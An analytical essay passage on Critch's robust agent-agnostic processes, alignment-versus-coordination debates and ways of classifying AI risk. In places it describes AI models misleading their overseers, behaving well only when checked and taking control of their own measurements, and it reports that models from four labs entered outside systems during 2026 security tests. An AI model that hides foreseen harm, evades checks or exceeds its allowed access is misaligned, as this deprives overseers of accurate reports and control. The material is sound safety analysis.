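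Competition rewards companies for producing a lot, but not for valuing production above everything else. Christiano thought a company could acquire that aim if someone who wanted production as a means delegated to a system that wanted it as an end, and he classed this as a failure of single-single alignment. He also pointed out that the machines in the story still get electricity and new factories while oxygen and farmland run short, so someone is solving supply problems very well. He argued that an aligned system would put the same effort into supplying its owners with oxygen.

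Critch's post partly supports the critics, because it describes the companies' "true objectives" as large, opaque networks of parameters left over from early training. Christiano read this as saying directly that the companies are misaligned. Critch replied that he would have called them "imperfectly aligned" but was happy to accept "misaligned".

Another commenter doubted that companies try to benefit their shareholders even now. Companies generally try to raise their share price, which is a different goal. Suppose an investor owns shares in a chemical plant and lives downstream from it. If the plant saves money by dumping waste in the river, her shares gain $500 in value, but she loses her drinking water. An AI system that faithfully tried to raise the share price would dump the waste.

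Christiano could correctly answer that such a system isn't aligned with the investor. But the company never asked for one that was, and the board that bought the system would probably say it works. The argument therefore requires more than aligning AI with what companies currently pursue, and the remaining part concerns company law and ownership more than machine learning.

### Alignment as a matter of degree

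Critch thought he and Christiano were using "aligned" differently. Christiano seemed to treat it as a yes-or-no property, while Critch meant an amount that research can increase. He considered it very unsafe to treat a number close to 1 as though it were exactly 1, because

1^(1,000,000) = 1, but 0.9999^(1,000,000) ≈ 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴.

The second figure can be read as a chain of decisions. If a system makes each decision acceptably with probability 0.9999 and its errors are independent, it will make about a hundred errors in a million decisions, and the chance that it makes none is effectively zero.

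Whether a hundred errors matter depends on whether anyone corrects them. If someone corrects 999 of every 1,000, only one decision in ten million leaves an uncorrected error, and the chance of getting through a million decisions without one is about 90%. The calculation is alarming for a system that nobody corrects, but much less so for one under steady supervision. It also doesn't show that the remaining errors would add up to something fatal, since many would be trivial or would cancel out.

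Critch considered a more hopeful possibility, in which any system that is aligned well enough tends to improve until its alignment is perfect. He doubted that a system could start very far from perfect alignment and still improve in this way. He also doubted that anyone could define how close a system must start without considering what other parties would demand, because a system's best behaviour towards its owner depends partly on how it has to bargain with other people's systems.

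Christiano was willing to discuss degrees of alignment, but he objected that the companies in the story serve their shareholders so badly that they aren't even approximately aligned.

### The chief executive whose board stops checking

In Critch's comments, a board tells its automated chief executive to skip their regular meetings, giving up the protection that the arithmetic shows it needs. Critch still called the software highly aligned, because it warns the directors that its decisions will suit them less and then obeys their instruction to hurry. He blamed the lack of a bargain between this board and the others, and mentioned antitrust law, which makes it risky for competitors to agree to slow down.

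Christiano thought the system was plainly misaligned. To him, a central example of what alignment research tries to prevent was an AI that keeps its owners happy with each decision while drifting further from what they really want. Another was an AI that behaves well only when someone can check, while understanding that its actions lead to its owner's death.

Their disagreement depends heavily on what the AI chief executive knows and tells the board. If it foresees that the company's course will eventually kill the directors but warns them only that its decisions will be a little less to their taste, it has misled them about the thing they care about most, and Christiano is right. If it has no idea where the course leads, it may be perfectly loyal and still fail because it forecasts badly. If it foresees the deaths and says so clearly, but the directors continue because they expect their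 rivals to continue anyway, it has done its job, and only an agreement between companies would help. Critch's description allows all three versions, though the mild warning he has the AI give fits Christiano's reading best.

A third participant in the discussion suspected that Critch and Christiano pictured the meetings differently. A system that one team can check in a couple of days probably starts out only slightly misaligned, as Critch supposed, but something is badly wrong with a system if checking it takes a large share of the effort that went into training it. Christiano may have expected checks to become much harder as systems became more capable.

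If checks are inexpensive, that supports Critch's claim about alignment but weakens his claim about competition, because a board gives up little by keeping them. He could reply that the main burden is delay. In an economy where automated companies settle contracts within minutes, a company that paused for two days could lose most of its business, even if it paid its checkers almost nothing.

### Owners who accept the outcome

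The argument also assumes that the people whom AI systems obey want humanity to survive. Critch told Christiano that in his story of the two cultures, the technology is aligned with the business-minded subculture A′, but the subculture's members are misaligned with preserving humanity. His 2024 account of successionists, who accept that machines will replace people, also attributes the misalignment to people, on a larger scale.

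The critics can reply that such people hold little power. One commenter on the 2024 account noted that people who would strongly oppose human extinction hold a large majority of economic and political power. On this view, the hard part is getting them to agree that extinction is coming and on which policy would prevent it, and AI could help them do both faster. The slow pace of Critch's process would then help, because people would have years to use AI's help before extinction.

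That reply works better against people who want humans replaced than against people who merely don't look far ahead. Critch's 2021 post cites an example by Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, in which a man called Bob uses an AI system with slightly odd values to plan his business. Bob's company thrives, but the AI's values shape the distant future, which Bob doesn't own or think about, and everyone else loses. Grace points out that this outcome requires both a careless user and a misaligned system, and she considers it a natural way for an economy to destroy the future. Making the AI share Bob's values would remove its odd goals but not Bob's lack of interest in the distant future.

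*Six Thoughts on AI Safety* defines alignment as "robust reasonable compliance" rather than as loving humanity. It lists AI-enabled mass surveillance and stronger authoritarian governments among the harms that technical means alone can't address. A system that is compliant in this sense would help a surveillance state. The essay also holds that humanity can survive an unaligned superintelligence, so on this account alignment is neither sufficient for safety nor necessary for survival.

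### Loyal systems that forecast badly

Even a loyal adviser can warn only about what it foresees. One commenter in the 2021 discussion proposed a version of Flash War in which no AI system disobeys or deceives anyone:

1. Leaders on both sides hand military decisions to AI systems, which they wrongly believe are extremely competent at them.
2. The systems make hair-trigger commitments to retaliate. They tell the leaders about these commitments and sincerely persuade them that this is the best strategy and won't end in catastrophe.
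3. Something triggers the commitments. The war moves too fast for the leaders to intervene, or they believe they would do worse without the AI.
4. The systems bargain badly and can't be sure of each other's resolve, so they fight on until humanity is extinct or can't recover.

Shulman found it particularly implausible that leaders would hand over control so completely and irreversibly to such incompetent systems. He argued that an AI powerful enough to control nuclear weapons should also be reasonably good at predicting nuclear war. He accepted that bargaining problems could lead to mutual destruction, but thought this shouldn't be a surprise on average, because the systems would give their leaders calibrated forecasts. In a calibrated forecast, events rated at 10%, for example, happen about one time in ten.

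The commenter replied that leaders might see their AI systems outperform people in many fields and wrongly assume the systems were equally good at war. Competition would encourage leaders to deploy the systems before they had properly tested that ability, and governments have trusted overconfident military bureaucracies before. If leaders could judge their systems correctly, that might be because research on cooperation between AI systems had built the simulations and tools they needed.

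Calibration is also hard to check for this kind of event. Weather forecasts can be scored against thousands of results a year, but there is no record of nuclear wars between AI-directed armies to score a forecast against. A system could therefore be well calibrated on ordinary matters and badly wrong about this one. Shulman's expectation that the abilities go together is reasonable, but the leaders would be relying on it without being able to test it.

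Leaders can also ignore an accurate forecast. Shulman granted that the United States and China "might well wreck the world" by knowingly taking enormous risks even if both had aligned AI advisers, though he thought they probably wouldn't.

### Honest advice to many competitors

An aligned AI advises its own principal, and its advice can be bad for everyone if many principals receive it. Suppose *N* equally powerful actors can each hurry or go slowly. An actor gains 5 by hurrying and loses 100 if it dies. If all of them hurry, everyone has a 50% chance of dying together, and each actor who hurries contributes equally to that risk. One actor's decision to hurry therefore adds 50/*N* percentage points to the risk, which is an expected loss of 50/*N* for that actor.

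| Number of actors | Risk that one actor adds by hurrying | Cost of that risk to the actor | Gain from hurrying | Honest advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 points | 25 | 5 | Go slowly |
| 5 | 10 points | 10 | 5 | Go slowly |
| 10 | 5 points | 5 | 5 | Either |
| 100 | 0.5 points | 0.5 | 5 | Hurry |

If a hundred actors each have a perfectly loyal and accurate AI, each AI tells its principal to hurry. All hundred hurry, and each accepts a loss worth 50 for a gain worth 5. Each AI would also tell its principal that a binding agreement to go slowly would leave everyone better off, but no AI can produce that agreement alone. This is a bargaining failure, meaning an outcome that all the parties dislike but reach because they couldn't make or enforce a deal. Critch later regretted not using the phrase more often in his stories, where he had thought this reading was obvious.

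Christiano agreed that an aligned system isn't automatically good at bargaining. Kosoy thought alignment might still solve most of the problem indirectly, because people with aligned but uncooperative AI could ask it to design AI that cooperates better. She argued that uncooperative systems would also have a reason to rebuild themselves as cooperative ones if they saw even a small chance that others would do the same. She said these questions needed more research.

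Critch wanted researchers to work on such methods in advance. He pointed to smart contracts as an early, modest example of a technical invention that lets people make commitments others can inspect. A hundred companies might each sign a program that slows that company down only if the other ninety-nine sign too. No company would risk being the only one to slow down, but a single holdout could block the deal, and someone would have to verify that the companies were slowing down.

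Christiano thought reasonably aligned AI systems would face coordination problems very similar to people's, and he would rather improve existing institutions than fund most of the technical work Critch recommended. Shulman objected that once AI systems are aligned and clever, they can do the research on cooperation themselves. He thought the most important bargaining has to happen before then, between the humans still developing them, rather than in the later period Critch focused on.

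### A halt enforced by a few governments

Shulman was optimistic mainly because few actors matter. In 2021 he put the annual output of the United States, its NATO allies and Japan at over $40 trillion and China's at over $14 trillion, in a world economy of over $130 trillion. Together that is about 42% of his world total. His world figure seems to be adjusted for price differences between countries, but his national figures aren't. At market exchange rates, world output in 2020 was about $85 trillion, so the two groups' share was closer to two-thirds. He noted that the AI and computing industries were even more concentrated.

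These governments regulate companies and have invaded small countries for much weaker reasons than the prospect of extinction. They have also avoided destroying each other with nuclear weapons. Shulman expected aligned advisers to tell them that conflict, or havens for unregulated AI, would end up killing everyone, including their own top leaders. Within each country, the advisers would help detect and suppress any company that tried to overthrow the government. Internationally, the few great powers could give up a lot of efficiency for safety and still stay ahead of smaller rivals.

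If two governments each set one rule for fifty companies, the choice moves from the bottom row of the table to the top, and each government does better by slowing its companies down even if the other doesn't. This result depends on how much a country fears falling behind. If it expects a faster rival to conquer it, and values avoiding this at 30 instead of 5, it does better by hurrying even with only two countries, and honest advisers would tell both governments so.

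Critch's version 1c, in which strict countries give in or decline, seems more likely among fifty medium-sized countries than among two or three blocs that dominate the world economy. Shulman acknowledged that his own argument would be undermined if AI let tiny firms or countries match the great powers in AI or in weapons of mass destruction before the great powers could prevent it.

*If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (2024) assumes that each advanced AI system reliably follows the wishes of whoever controls it, and that some of these systems can improve themselves. Someone would then have to take drastic action to stop other people from building more self-improving systems. A company that controlled the first one might not dare to. A government is more likely to act, but doing so could start a nuclear war. If nobody acts, the number of these systems grows until an owner orders something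 disastrous and the system, being aligned, carries it out.

Historical precedents point both ways. One commenter compared the optimistic case to nuclear deterrence, arguing that the many near misses since 1945 paradoxically suggest a strong pressure away from the worst outcome, and compared the pessimistic case to climate policy. A later contributor to the debate over gradual disempowerment also cited climate policy, where governments have had detailed scientific warnings of dire consequences but coordinated action still falls short. Short-term interests capture political systems, which struggle to pass unpopular measures. AI could make this worse by giving those interests better tools for persuading the public.

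Shulman expected leaders facing their own imminent deaths to respond as they do to nuclear war, not as they do to distant harm to other people. This is convincing for a crisis that leaders can see. But for most of its development, the Production Web looks much more like climate change, with cheap goods now and danger later. By the time it looks like a nuclear threat, its factories are everywhere and well defended. Whether leaders act in time therefore depends on how early their AI advisers can make a convincing forecast.

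Trusted AI advisers might improve matters even where human experts fail. Supporters of this idea cite some European countries that haggled over Covid-19 vaccine prices, got less vaccine early on, and by this account lost $10 or $100 for every dollar they saved. A credible AI adviser could have explained this to politicians, who could then have cited its advice when the public complained. The example isn't entirely reassuring, because some economists gave the same advice at the time.

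In 2026 the heads of the leading AI companies called for slower development, and OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training, but no new law had followed by early December. This is only weak evidence against Shulman, because some politicians distrusted the company heads for having an interest in the rules, and no one presented a forecast of imminent death that the government's own AI systems had confirmed.

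### Two failures at once

In reply to Shulman, Critch estimated at least a 10% chance that two or more cultures would race to the bottom this century, each gradually giving up control of its technology until humanity involuntarily died out. He put the chance of a unipolar takeover at about 3% at most. He said both estimates had fallen significantly in about three years because computer scientists had begun to discuss harmful outcomes more openly and governments were pressing to regulate the industry. By October 2024 he had raised his estimate for gradual extinction involving many parties to 50%.

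The comparison between 10% and 3% doesn't show that alignment would fail to help. Shulman pointed out that a rebellion by misaligned systems from several companies or countries would count as multipolar, and he considered such a rebellion a substantial possibility. Competition could cause one by rewarding whoever spends less on alignment. He thought reasonably effective alignment, meaning that an AI tries to help its user and doesn't lie to or murder them, would eliminate most of the risk, however many companies were involved.

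Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who summarised the debate for his *Alignment Newsletter*, thought the stories needed failures of both alignment and coordination, and that removing or greatly reducing either failure would make the stories implausible. If alignment had a 40% chance of falling short and coordination had an independent 50% chance, the chance of both would be 20%, and halving either number would reduce it to 10%. The two probably aren't independent, since companies in a race have less time for alignment, and they would gain less by skimping on alignment if it were easier. Critch agreed with Shah's reading. He described the problem as a failure to cooperate on alignment, and said that solving it requires being good at both cooperation and alignment.

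Shah applied the same reading to Christiano's "Another (outer) alignment failure story", published on 7 April 2021, a week after Critch's post. The failure is "outer" because the goal that people train the systems to pursue only approximates what they want. In the story, AI systems come to run factories, invest money and design weapons, and people train them to produce results that look good. When a system learns to do this in a harmful way, people notice, improve their measurements and use other AI systems as auditors. This works until the world becomes too complicated for people to evaluate and the systems gain control of the measurements themselves.

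Shah found the two stories quite similar, and both involve prosperity, growing confusion and a late discovery that nobody can stop the machines. But Critch's boards and governments give up oversight to keep pace with rivals, while Christiano's society supervises its machines fairly competently and still fails. A commenter concluded that if slightly misaligned systems stay safe as long as people keep watching them, reducing competitive pressure and building strong institutions could be a lasting solution. If Christiano's story is realistic, however, constant vigilance only delays the disaster, and people have to fix the systems' goals. Slowing the race could still help by giving researchers more time to find the fix.

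Shah guessed that technical researchers could currently do somewhat more good by working on alignment than on coordination, but he thought a researcher's own interest in a topic mattered more. Critch emphatically agreed about the importance of interest and didn't want alignment researchers to change fields. But he wanted newcomers to consider cooperation, because hardly anyone worried about extinction was studying it and companies already had strong commercial reasons to make their systems obedient.

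Christiano saw a contradiction in that last reason. Critch had argued that companies would deploy only reliable technology, yet in his stories they adopt less reliably aligned systems because those systems are more capable, and the shareholders end up with nothing. Critch answered that companies need their systems to meet a threshold of reliability but have little reason to exceed it. He expected the default threshold to be the reliability a system needs to serve its owner against competitors, which is lower than what humanity needs to survive in a world full of such systems.

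Christiano also said he would change his mind about where newcomers should go if trillion-dollar companies gave up on making their systems do what they want. Nothing like that had happened by the end of 2026. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra partly because it ignored instructions, as a company that cares about obedience would. But OpenAI had wanted an obedient model all along and had failed to produce one, which supports Christiano's view that commercial incentives won't solve alignment by themselves.

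## Whether the concept separates structural from agent-driven risk

Analysts often separate structural risk, which arises from the relations and incentives between actors, from agent-driven risk, which they trace to the aims or faults of particular people, organisations or AI systems. A RAAP seems to offer a way to tell them apart. If a disaster would happen whoever took part, its causes are structural, and otherwise they lie in the participants. Shah read Critch's stories as needing two failures, one in the AI systems and one in the dealings between their owners, which makes the stories hard to classify.

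### Four ways of sorting AI risk

In 2019 most analysts recognised two kinds of AI risk. In misuse, somebody uses AI unethically, for example to fake a video of a politician. In an accident, an AI system behaves in a way its makers didn't intend. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, objected that both categories direct attention to the last step before the harm. They added a structural perspective, which considers how a technology changes people's situation and how that situation affects the way they use it.

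One of their examples is the outbreak of World War I. On one account, which historians still dispute, Europe's interlocking railway timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. Nobody misused the trains, and they ran as intended, but they may have helped turn a crisis into a war.

Their other main example, a 2018 crash in which an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian, looks like an ordinary accident. Commentators blamed the car's vision system, but investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the brake off because they feared that oversensitive braking would make the car look worse than its rivals. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of cutting the project.

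Critch and Russell sort risks by accountability. They ask whose actions lead to the harm, whether those people are acting as one, and whether they mean to cause it. The answers form a decision tree with six endpoints. Five cover technology with identifiable creators: its effects are bigger than the creators expected, its effects are worse than they expected, the creators don't care about the harm, criminals use it as a weapon, or states do. The sixth, "diffusion of responsibility", covers harm from technology that no single institution was primarily responsible for creating. Critch and Russell admit that a classification can be complete and still useless, and give the example of sorting disasters by whether they happen on a prime-numbered day of the month.

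Google DeepMind's researchers group risks by what would reduce them. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, describe four areas:

- In misuse, a user tells the AI system to cause harm.
- In misalignment, the AI system knowingly causes harm that its developer didn't intend.
- In a mistake, the AI system causes harm without realising it.
- Structural risks come from dynamics among several people, organisations or AI systems. Changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would not have prevented the harm.

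The first author is Rohin Shah, who also reviewed Critch's stories, and Dafoe is a coauthor. They warn that the areas overlap and don't cover everything. Their plan leaves out structural risks because each tends to need its own remedy and an AI developer can't easily create the norms or institutions involved.

In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) classify AI risks by who or what is primarily responsible for the harm. They call it misuse if people are responsible and misalignment if an AI system is. The rest, such as mass unemployment, are systemic risks, which arise as societies come to rely on AI. These can occur even if no single AI system behaves badly, and responsibility for them is spread across many actors.

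Unlike Critch, Grey and Segerie treat competition as a "risk amplifier", like accidents, corporate indifference and failures to coordinate. It makes misuse, misalignment and systemic risk more likely and more severe. If they are right, finding competitive pressure behind a disaster doesn't show that the disaster was structural, because some competitive pressure is behind most AI risks.

The table applies the four schemes to the Uber crash and to Critch's Production Web. Some of these placements are judgements that the schemes' inventors might dispute.

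| Scheme | The Uber crash | The Production Web |
|---|---|---|
| Zwetsloot and Dafoe | An accident with structural causes | Structural |
| Critch and Russell | Worse than expected, or indifference, depending on what managers knew | Diffusion of responsibility |
| Shah and colleagues | A mistake, with structural causes | Structural, and misalignment if the companies' software knows what it is doing |
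| Grey and Segerie | An accident, which amplifies other risks but has no category of its own | Systemic, with some misalignment |

The schemes agree much better about the Production Web than about the crash, probably because the Production Web story has no central culprit and the crash has several possible ones. Most real risks are more like the crash. Grey and Segerie cite an analysis of more than 1,600 documented AI risks, many of which don't fit any single category. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) face the same difficulty with a newer scheme in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* They distinguish autonomous misalignment, harmful human use, organisational failure and competitive deployment because each may need different safeguards, but they expect these to interact.

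### The RAAP test as a sorter

Zwetsloot and Dafoe, like Shah and colleagues, ask what would happen if one participant behaved differently. On its own, that question misclassifies harm that two people cause independently. Suppose two angry former employees, unknown to each other, both plan to wipe a company's files on the same night. Stopping only one of them would not save the files, so the harm would wrongly count as structural. Shah and colleagues avoid this result by requiring that the harm come from dynamics among the parties. The RAAP test avoids it more directly, because it involves replacing both people. Nearly anyone else in their position would have left the files alone, so the harm is agent-driven.

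The RAAP test also differs from a test of accountability. In one of Critch and Russell's stories, a company called X-corp automatically tries out changes to its software and keeps whatever attracts users. The system learns to make users cause problems for each other that only X-corp's tools can solve. Some employees complain, but the company keeps putting off changing a profitable strategy. Critch and Russell classify this as indifference because one company is clearly responsible. But if ten rivals were running similar trials, and any of them would have kept a method that worked, replacing X-corp's managers would change only which company did the harm. The process would be agent-agnostic, but X-corp would still be responsible for its own part.

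Conversely, a harm that many agents cause together may still depend on which agents they are. Critch and Russell classify the flash crash of 2010 as diffusion of responsibility because algorithms from many companies combined to cause it. This doesn't show that other algorithms would also have crashed the market. In the simulated markets described earlier, whether a bubble formed depended on which language model did the trading.

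Whether something counts as a RAAP is a matter of degree, because it depends on how many of the possible replacements would produce the same outcome. This degree can't be turned into a percentage of risk that is structural, as the model of the AI race illustrates. With two teams that knew nobody's capability, halving their enmity reduced the chance of disaster from 50% to zero. Now suppose the original teams stay, but a new rule halves the speed that a team gains by skipping precautions. This is equivalent to doubling μ in the formula *s* = μ/(*en*), which has the same effect as halving *e*, so the chance of disaster is again zero. Either change alone removes all of the risk, so 100% of it could be attributed to the agents or to the structure.

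*Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, an online post co-written by Jess Whittlestone, reaches a similar view without the arithmetic. It describes its writers' confusion about where structural risk ends, especially when accidents have structural causes, such as a developer's incentive to skimp on safety. It concludes that structure is mainly a perspective one can take on any risk, so it makes little sense to ask what proportion of existential risk from AI is structural. One can still ask how much changing people's incentives would reduce a particular risk, compared with other measures.

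They also describe Critch's concept as essentially the same as looking for structural causes, which they define as incentives that make harmful actions more likely, even for competent and well-meaning people. The two ideas are close, but calling something a RAAP is a stronger claim. Suppose a bonus for fast delivery raises the chance that a van driver will crash this year from 1% to 3%. The bonus is a structural cause of any crash that follows, and two-thirds of the risk comes from it. But a RAAP would lead to a crash whoever was driving, and here 97 drivers in 100 would finish the year without one. If the firm has 200 vans and the drivers' luck is independent, the chance of at least one crash is about 99.8%, so the process that leads to a crash somewhere in the firm comes much closer to being a RAAP.

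The example of the vans also shows that the verdict depends heavily on how the outcome is described. If the account of the railways is right, a great European war at some point in the 1910s may have been likely under many different ministers. A war that began in the summer of 1914, after a particular murder in Sarajevo, depended on many more individuals. People who agree on every fact can therefore choose the broad description if they want to blame the structure, or the narrow one if they want to blame a minister.

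One event can therefore be both structural and agent-driven. In his 2021 post *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch says that the labels "harmful accident" and "harmful RAAP" are not mutually exclusive and correspond to complementary ways of making bad events less likely. His Flash War is an example because it needs both a faulty detector and mutual deterrence.

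His comparison with chemistry and biology, which can both describe the same body correctly, fits descriptions better than predictions. "There would have been no disaster if this company had been careful" and "another company would have caused it" can't both be true. People who take the two views will often make such opposite claims, and only evidence about what other companies would have done can show which is true.

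### Four companies and one tester

Incidents in 2026 show how difficult this evidence is to get. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google each entered outside computer systems during security tests. Anthropic disclosed its cases at the end of July, OpenAI and Meta in early August, and Google in September. OpenAI's case is separate from the attack on Hugging Face. These facts alone might suggest that the race between AI companies produces such breaches whichever company is involved.

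But the companies had all used the same tester, an Israeli start-up called Irregular. Irregular typically tells a model that it is in a safe environment and should do whatever is necessary to reach its goal, according to The Indian Express' *How do you safely test 'superhuman' AI models?* (2026). In these tests, an error in the settings gave the models internet access. An Irregular spokesperson described the Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta cases as "the exact same evaluation-environment issue" (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, reported that Irregular said the same of all four labs' cases.

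The breaches are therefore closer to one event than to four. If each company had hired its own tester, and each tester had an independent 5% chance of making such an error, the chance that all four companies would be affected is 0.05⁴, or 1 in 160,000. With one shared tester it is 5%. Sharing a tester makes it less likely that any company is affected (5% instead of about 19%), but any error affects all four, so the expected number of companies affected is 0.2 in both cases. The shared contractor explains the repetition well, but it doesn't explain why a model with internet access would use that access to enter somebody else's system.

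Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, attributed that part to the models, which he said had compounded the error by acting in powerful and unexpected ways. Models from four rival companies did broadly the same thing, but this is limited evidence that the behaviour doesn't depend on the model, because they were similar kinds of agents with similar instructions to attack. We would learn much more about agent-agnosticism from a model that refused to touch any system it couldn't confirm was part of the test than from a fourth model of the same kind.

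Four cases also don't show that the models usually behave this way. If Irregular had run each company's model 100 times with the wrong settings, and a model entered an outside system in only 2% of runs, each company would have an 87% chance of at least one breach, and the chance that all four would have one would be about 57%. To tell whether the models' behaviour was typical, one would need to know how many runs had internet access and ended harmlessly.

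The companies' shared circumstances explain why they had the same tester. Antena 3's *Un mic startup israelian, în centrul incidentelor* (2026), a Romanian account of a CNBC story, quotes Sundeep Bhimireddy, who runs AI at another start-up, as saying that the big AI companies don't want to grade their own work and depend on a small number of specialised firms. This is a structural cause, but it isn't a race to the bottom, since hiring an outside tester is a precaution. It also doesn't explain the wrong settings, which a tester with one relaxed client could have chosen too.

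Whether the risk counts as structural again depends on how the outcome is defined. If the outcome is "models from these four companies enter outside systems during Irregular's tests", a single correct setting at one firm would have prevented it, so it doesn't meet Shah and colleagues' definition of a structural risk. If the outcome is "some company's model enters an outside system during a test in 2026", correcting that setting might not have prevented it, because companies were testing increasingly strong attackers and other testers can also make mistakes. This is plausible, but the four breaches give it little support because they all came from one tester's error.

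The disclosures offer a better comparison. Constantin reported that Irregular told the companies in late July, yet they went public in stages over about seven weeks. All four were rivals in the same industry, with the same contractor and the same kind of incident. They may have had different amounts to investigate, but their position in the race clearly didn't determine when they disclosed.

### Moving one member or the whole group

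A concept that doesn't sort risks neatly can still be useful if it leads people to better remedies. Critch's main practical claim is that changing one AI system or company might not be enough, and might even be harder than changing the structure of society. He supports it with the example of a group walking to a restaurant, which can be easier to redirect as a whole than one person at a time.

Suppose six walkers each score an evening by how much they like the place, plus 1 for every companion who is there. They rate the restaurant 2 and a nearby café 3. If they all eat at the restaurant, each gets 2 + 5 = 7. A walker who goes to the café alone gets 3, so luring just her away would take an offer worth more than 4. If all six go to the café, each gets 3 + 5 = 8, so they need someone to suggest the move but no bribe, and once there nobody wants to go back to the restaurant alone. Similarly,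 Sweden switched overnight from driving on the left to driving on the right in September 1967, a change no driver could safely have made alone.

This works because the walkers and the drivers mainly want to do what everyone else is doing. In a race, each company gains by doing something different from the rest. In the previous section's example, each of a hundred actors gained 5 by hurrying and lost only 0.5 through the risk it added. If someone persuaded all hundred to slow down, each would still gain 4.5 by speeding up again. Moving the group is then harder than moving one careful member, because somebody has to keep the group from moving back.

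Critch says only that moving the whole group is "sometimes" easier, and the claim fits some AI problems quite well. If companies dislike a testing practice but keep it because customers expect results in that form, one agreed change could be enough. After the breaches, AI companies and security firms began jointly reconsidering how they test advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026). A common standard for isolating such tests would be little burden to each firm if its rivals adopted it too. A common speed limit on AI development, by contrast, is much more like the race.

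For problems of that kind, Zwetsloot and Dafoe list what collective norms require: a shared definition of the problem, agreement on where to draw lines, technical means of monitoring them, and political means of punishing anyone who crosses them. In 2026 the AI companies had something close to a shared definition, but they were still arguing about how to measure progress, and nobody had the power to punish a company that broke its commitments.

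### Aligning agents or changing rules

In practice, Critch's two kinds of remedy, making agents care about human survival and reducing competitive pressure, often depend on each other. Shah and colleagues point out that techniques for aligning AI with any chosen target would let governments hold models to loosely worded rules, such as a requirement to be fair to customers. Without these techniques, a government could pass such a rule, but developers wouldn't know how to build a model that follows it.

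A change of rules can also leave the process intact if it applies in too few countries. Critch and Russell warn that unless other countries adopt rules like the European Union's data protection law, such rules may determine only where harmful algorithms run, not whether they run. A local ban on a profitable practice may only reassign the roles in the process if a company in another country takes up the practice.

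Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield proposed regulatory markets to cope with the speed of AI development. Governments would license competing private regulators, set the goals they have to meet, and require AI companies to buy oversight from them. If this worked as the protective RAAP that Critch saw in it, another regulator would take over when a good one failed or retired.

The scheme needs protection from the pressure it is supposed to control. Suppose a strict regulator delays a product by four weeks and a lenient one by one week, and each week costs the company $5 million. The company saves $15 million with the lenient regulator, and will choose it unless the government can tell the two apart. This is easy if lenient regulators' clients have accidents every month, but if the danger is a disaster that happens once in fifty years, a lenient regulator could have a spotless record for decades.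 The government would then have to judge regulators by near misses or its own spot checks. Irregular did voluntary testing, not regulation, but its work shows a smaller version of the difficulty, since the public learned of the errors only after they had led to breaches.

Researchers could also test whole institutions in simulation, as they now test individual models. They might simulate a committee of AI agents, turn more and more of them into saboteurs, and record when the committee's decisions go wrong. To see what such a test would measure, suppose eleven members vote on a question with a right and a wrong answer, an honest member votes correctly 70% of the time, and a saboteur always votes for the wrong answer.

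| Saboteurs among 11 members | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|
| 0 | 92% |
| 2 | 73% |
| 4 | 33% |

A committee of honest members is right more often than any one of them, regardless of who the members are. With two saboteurs it is barely better than a single honest member, and with four it is worse than a coin toss. These results are far more informative than calling the committee robust, because they show how many members can be replaced before the committee loses its advantage. Simulated saboteurs might be too mild, though, because companies train language models to be cooperative. A model that often fails to sabotage would make a weak institution look strong.

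Critch's 2024 plan to protect industries that serve humans works differently from both regulators and tests. It leaves competition in place and tries to make some of it favor people. A hospital needs living patients whether a doctor, an accountant or an AI system runs it, so whoever runs it has a reason beyond kindness to keep people alive. Running a mine that sells only to automated steelworks provides no such reason. But treating patients stays worthwhile only while they have money or political support, which a hospital can't provide. The plan therefore removes less of the competitive pressure than an enforced limit on speed, but it needs much less agreement to start, since one company can open a clinic without asking its rivals.

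One way to choose among these remedies is to sort problems by who can act on them. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report that the Australian government commissioned, do this for AI agents that deal with each other. They distinguish three situations:

1. One organisation governs all the agents and can change any of them.
2. Several organisations deploy agents in a shared environment under agreed rules, and none can change the others' agents alone.
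3. Agents meet on the open internet, with no central authority.

Control moves further from the individual organisation at each step, towards shared agreements and then public infrastructure. Reid and colleagues identify who is in a position to act on each risk, and describe the gap where no existing body can handle it. Their scheme doesn't require anyone to decide whether a risk is fundamentally structural. Critch's concept helps analysts notice that the person or company nearest the harm may not have the power to prevent the next one, and the scheme gives this insight a more practical form.

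### Whether the process excuses the people

Attributing a disaster to a process can sound like saying that no one caused it. In a comment on *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x risk dichotomy*, Rohin Shah wrote that "accident" still lets people assign blame when a company has sold a product, as many did with Boeing after the 737 MAX crashes, whereas "structural" suggested to him that the problem lay in the structure and that no specific person or organisation was in the wrong.

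The Uber crash raised the same worry. A reader of the post that Whittlestone co-wrote objected to calling the crash an accident. The reader argued that the engineers must have realised that switching off the brake would make the car less safe, even if they told themselves they had no choice because their jobs were at risk. The post had also listed structural causes, and one of its writers later preferred to say that things go wrong through bad intentions, incompetence or incentives, often through a mixture of all three.

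A participant in the same discussion suggested borrowing the law's grades of fault, which depend on what somebody intended and knew:

| Grade | State of mind |
|---|---|
| Intent | Wanted the harm |
| Oblique intent | Knew the harm would be a side effect |
| Recklessness | Knew there was a chance of harm |
| Negligence | Should have known there was a chance |
| Accident | Couldn't have been expected to know |

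This scale doesn't include competitive pressure, which can explain why a company took a risk but doesn't change what the company knew. A developer who knowingly releases a dangerous model because a rival is about to do so is reckless, whether or not the rival would have gone first. Similarly, someone who takes a television from a shop during a riot is a thief even if another looter would have taken it a minute later. The claim that someone else would have done it may be true, and may help police plan for future riots, but it isn't a defence.

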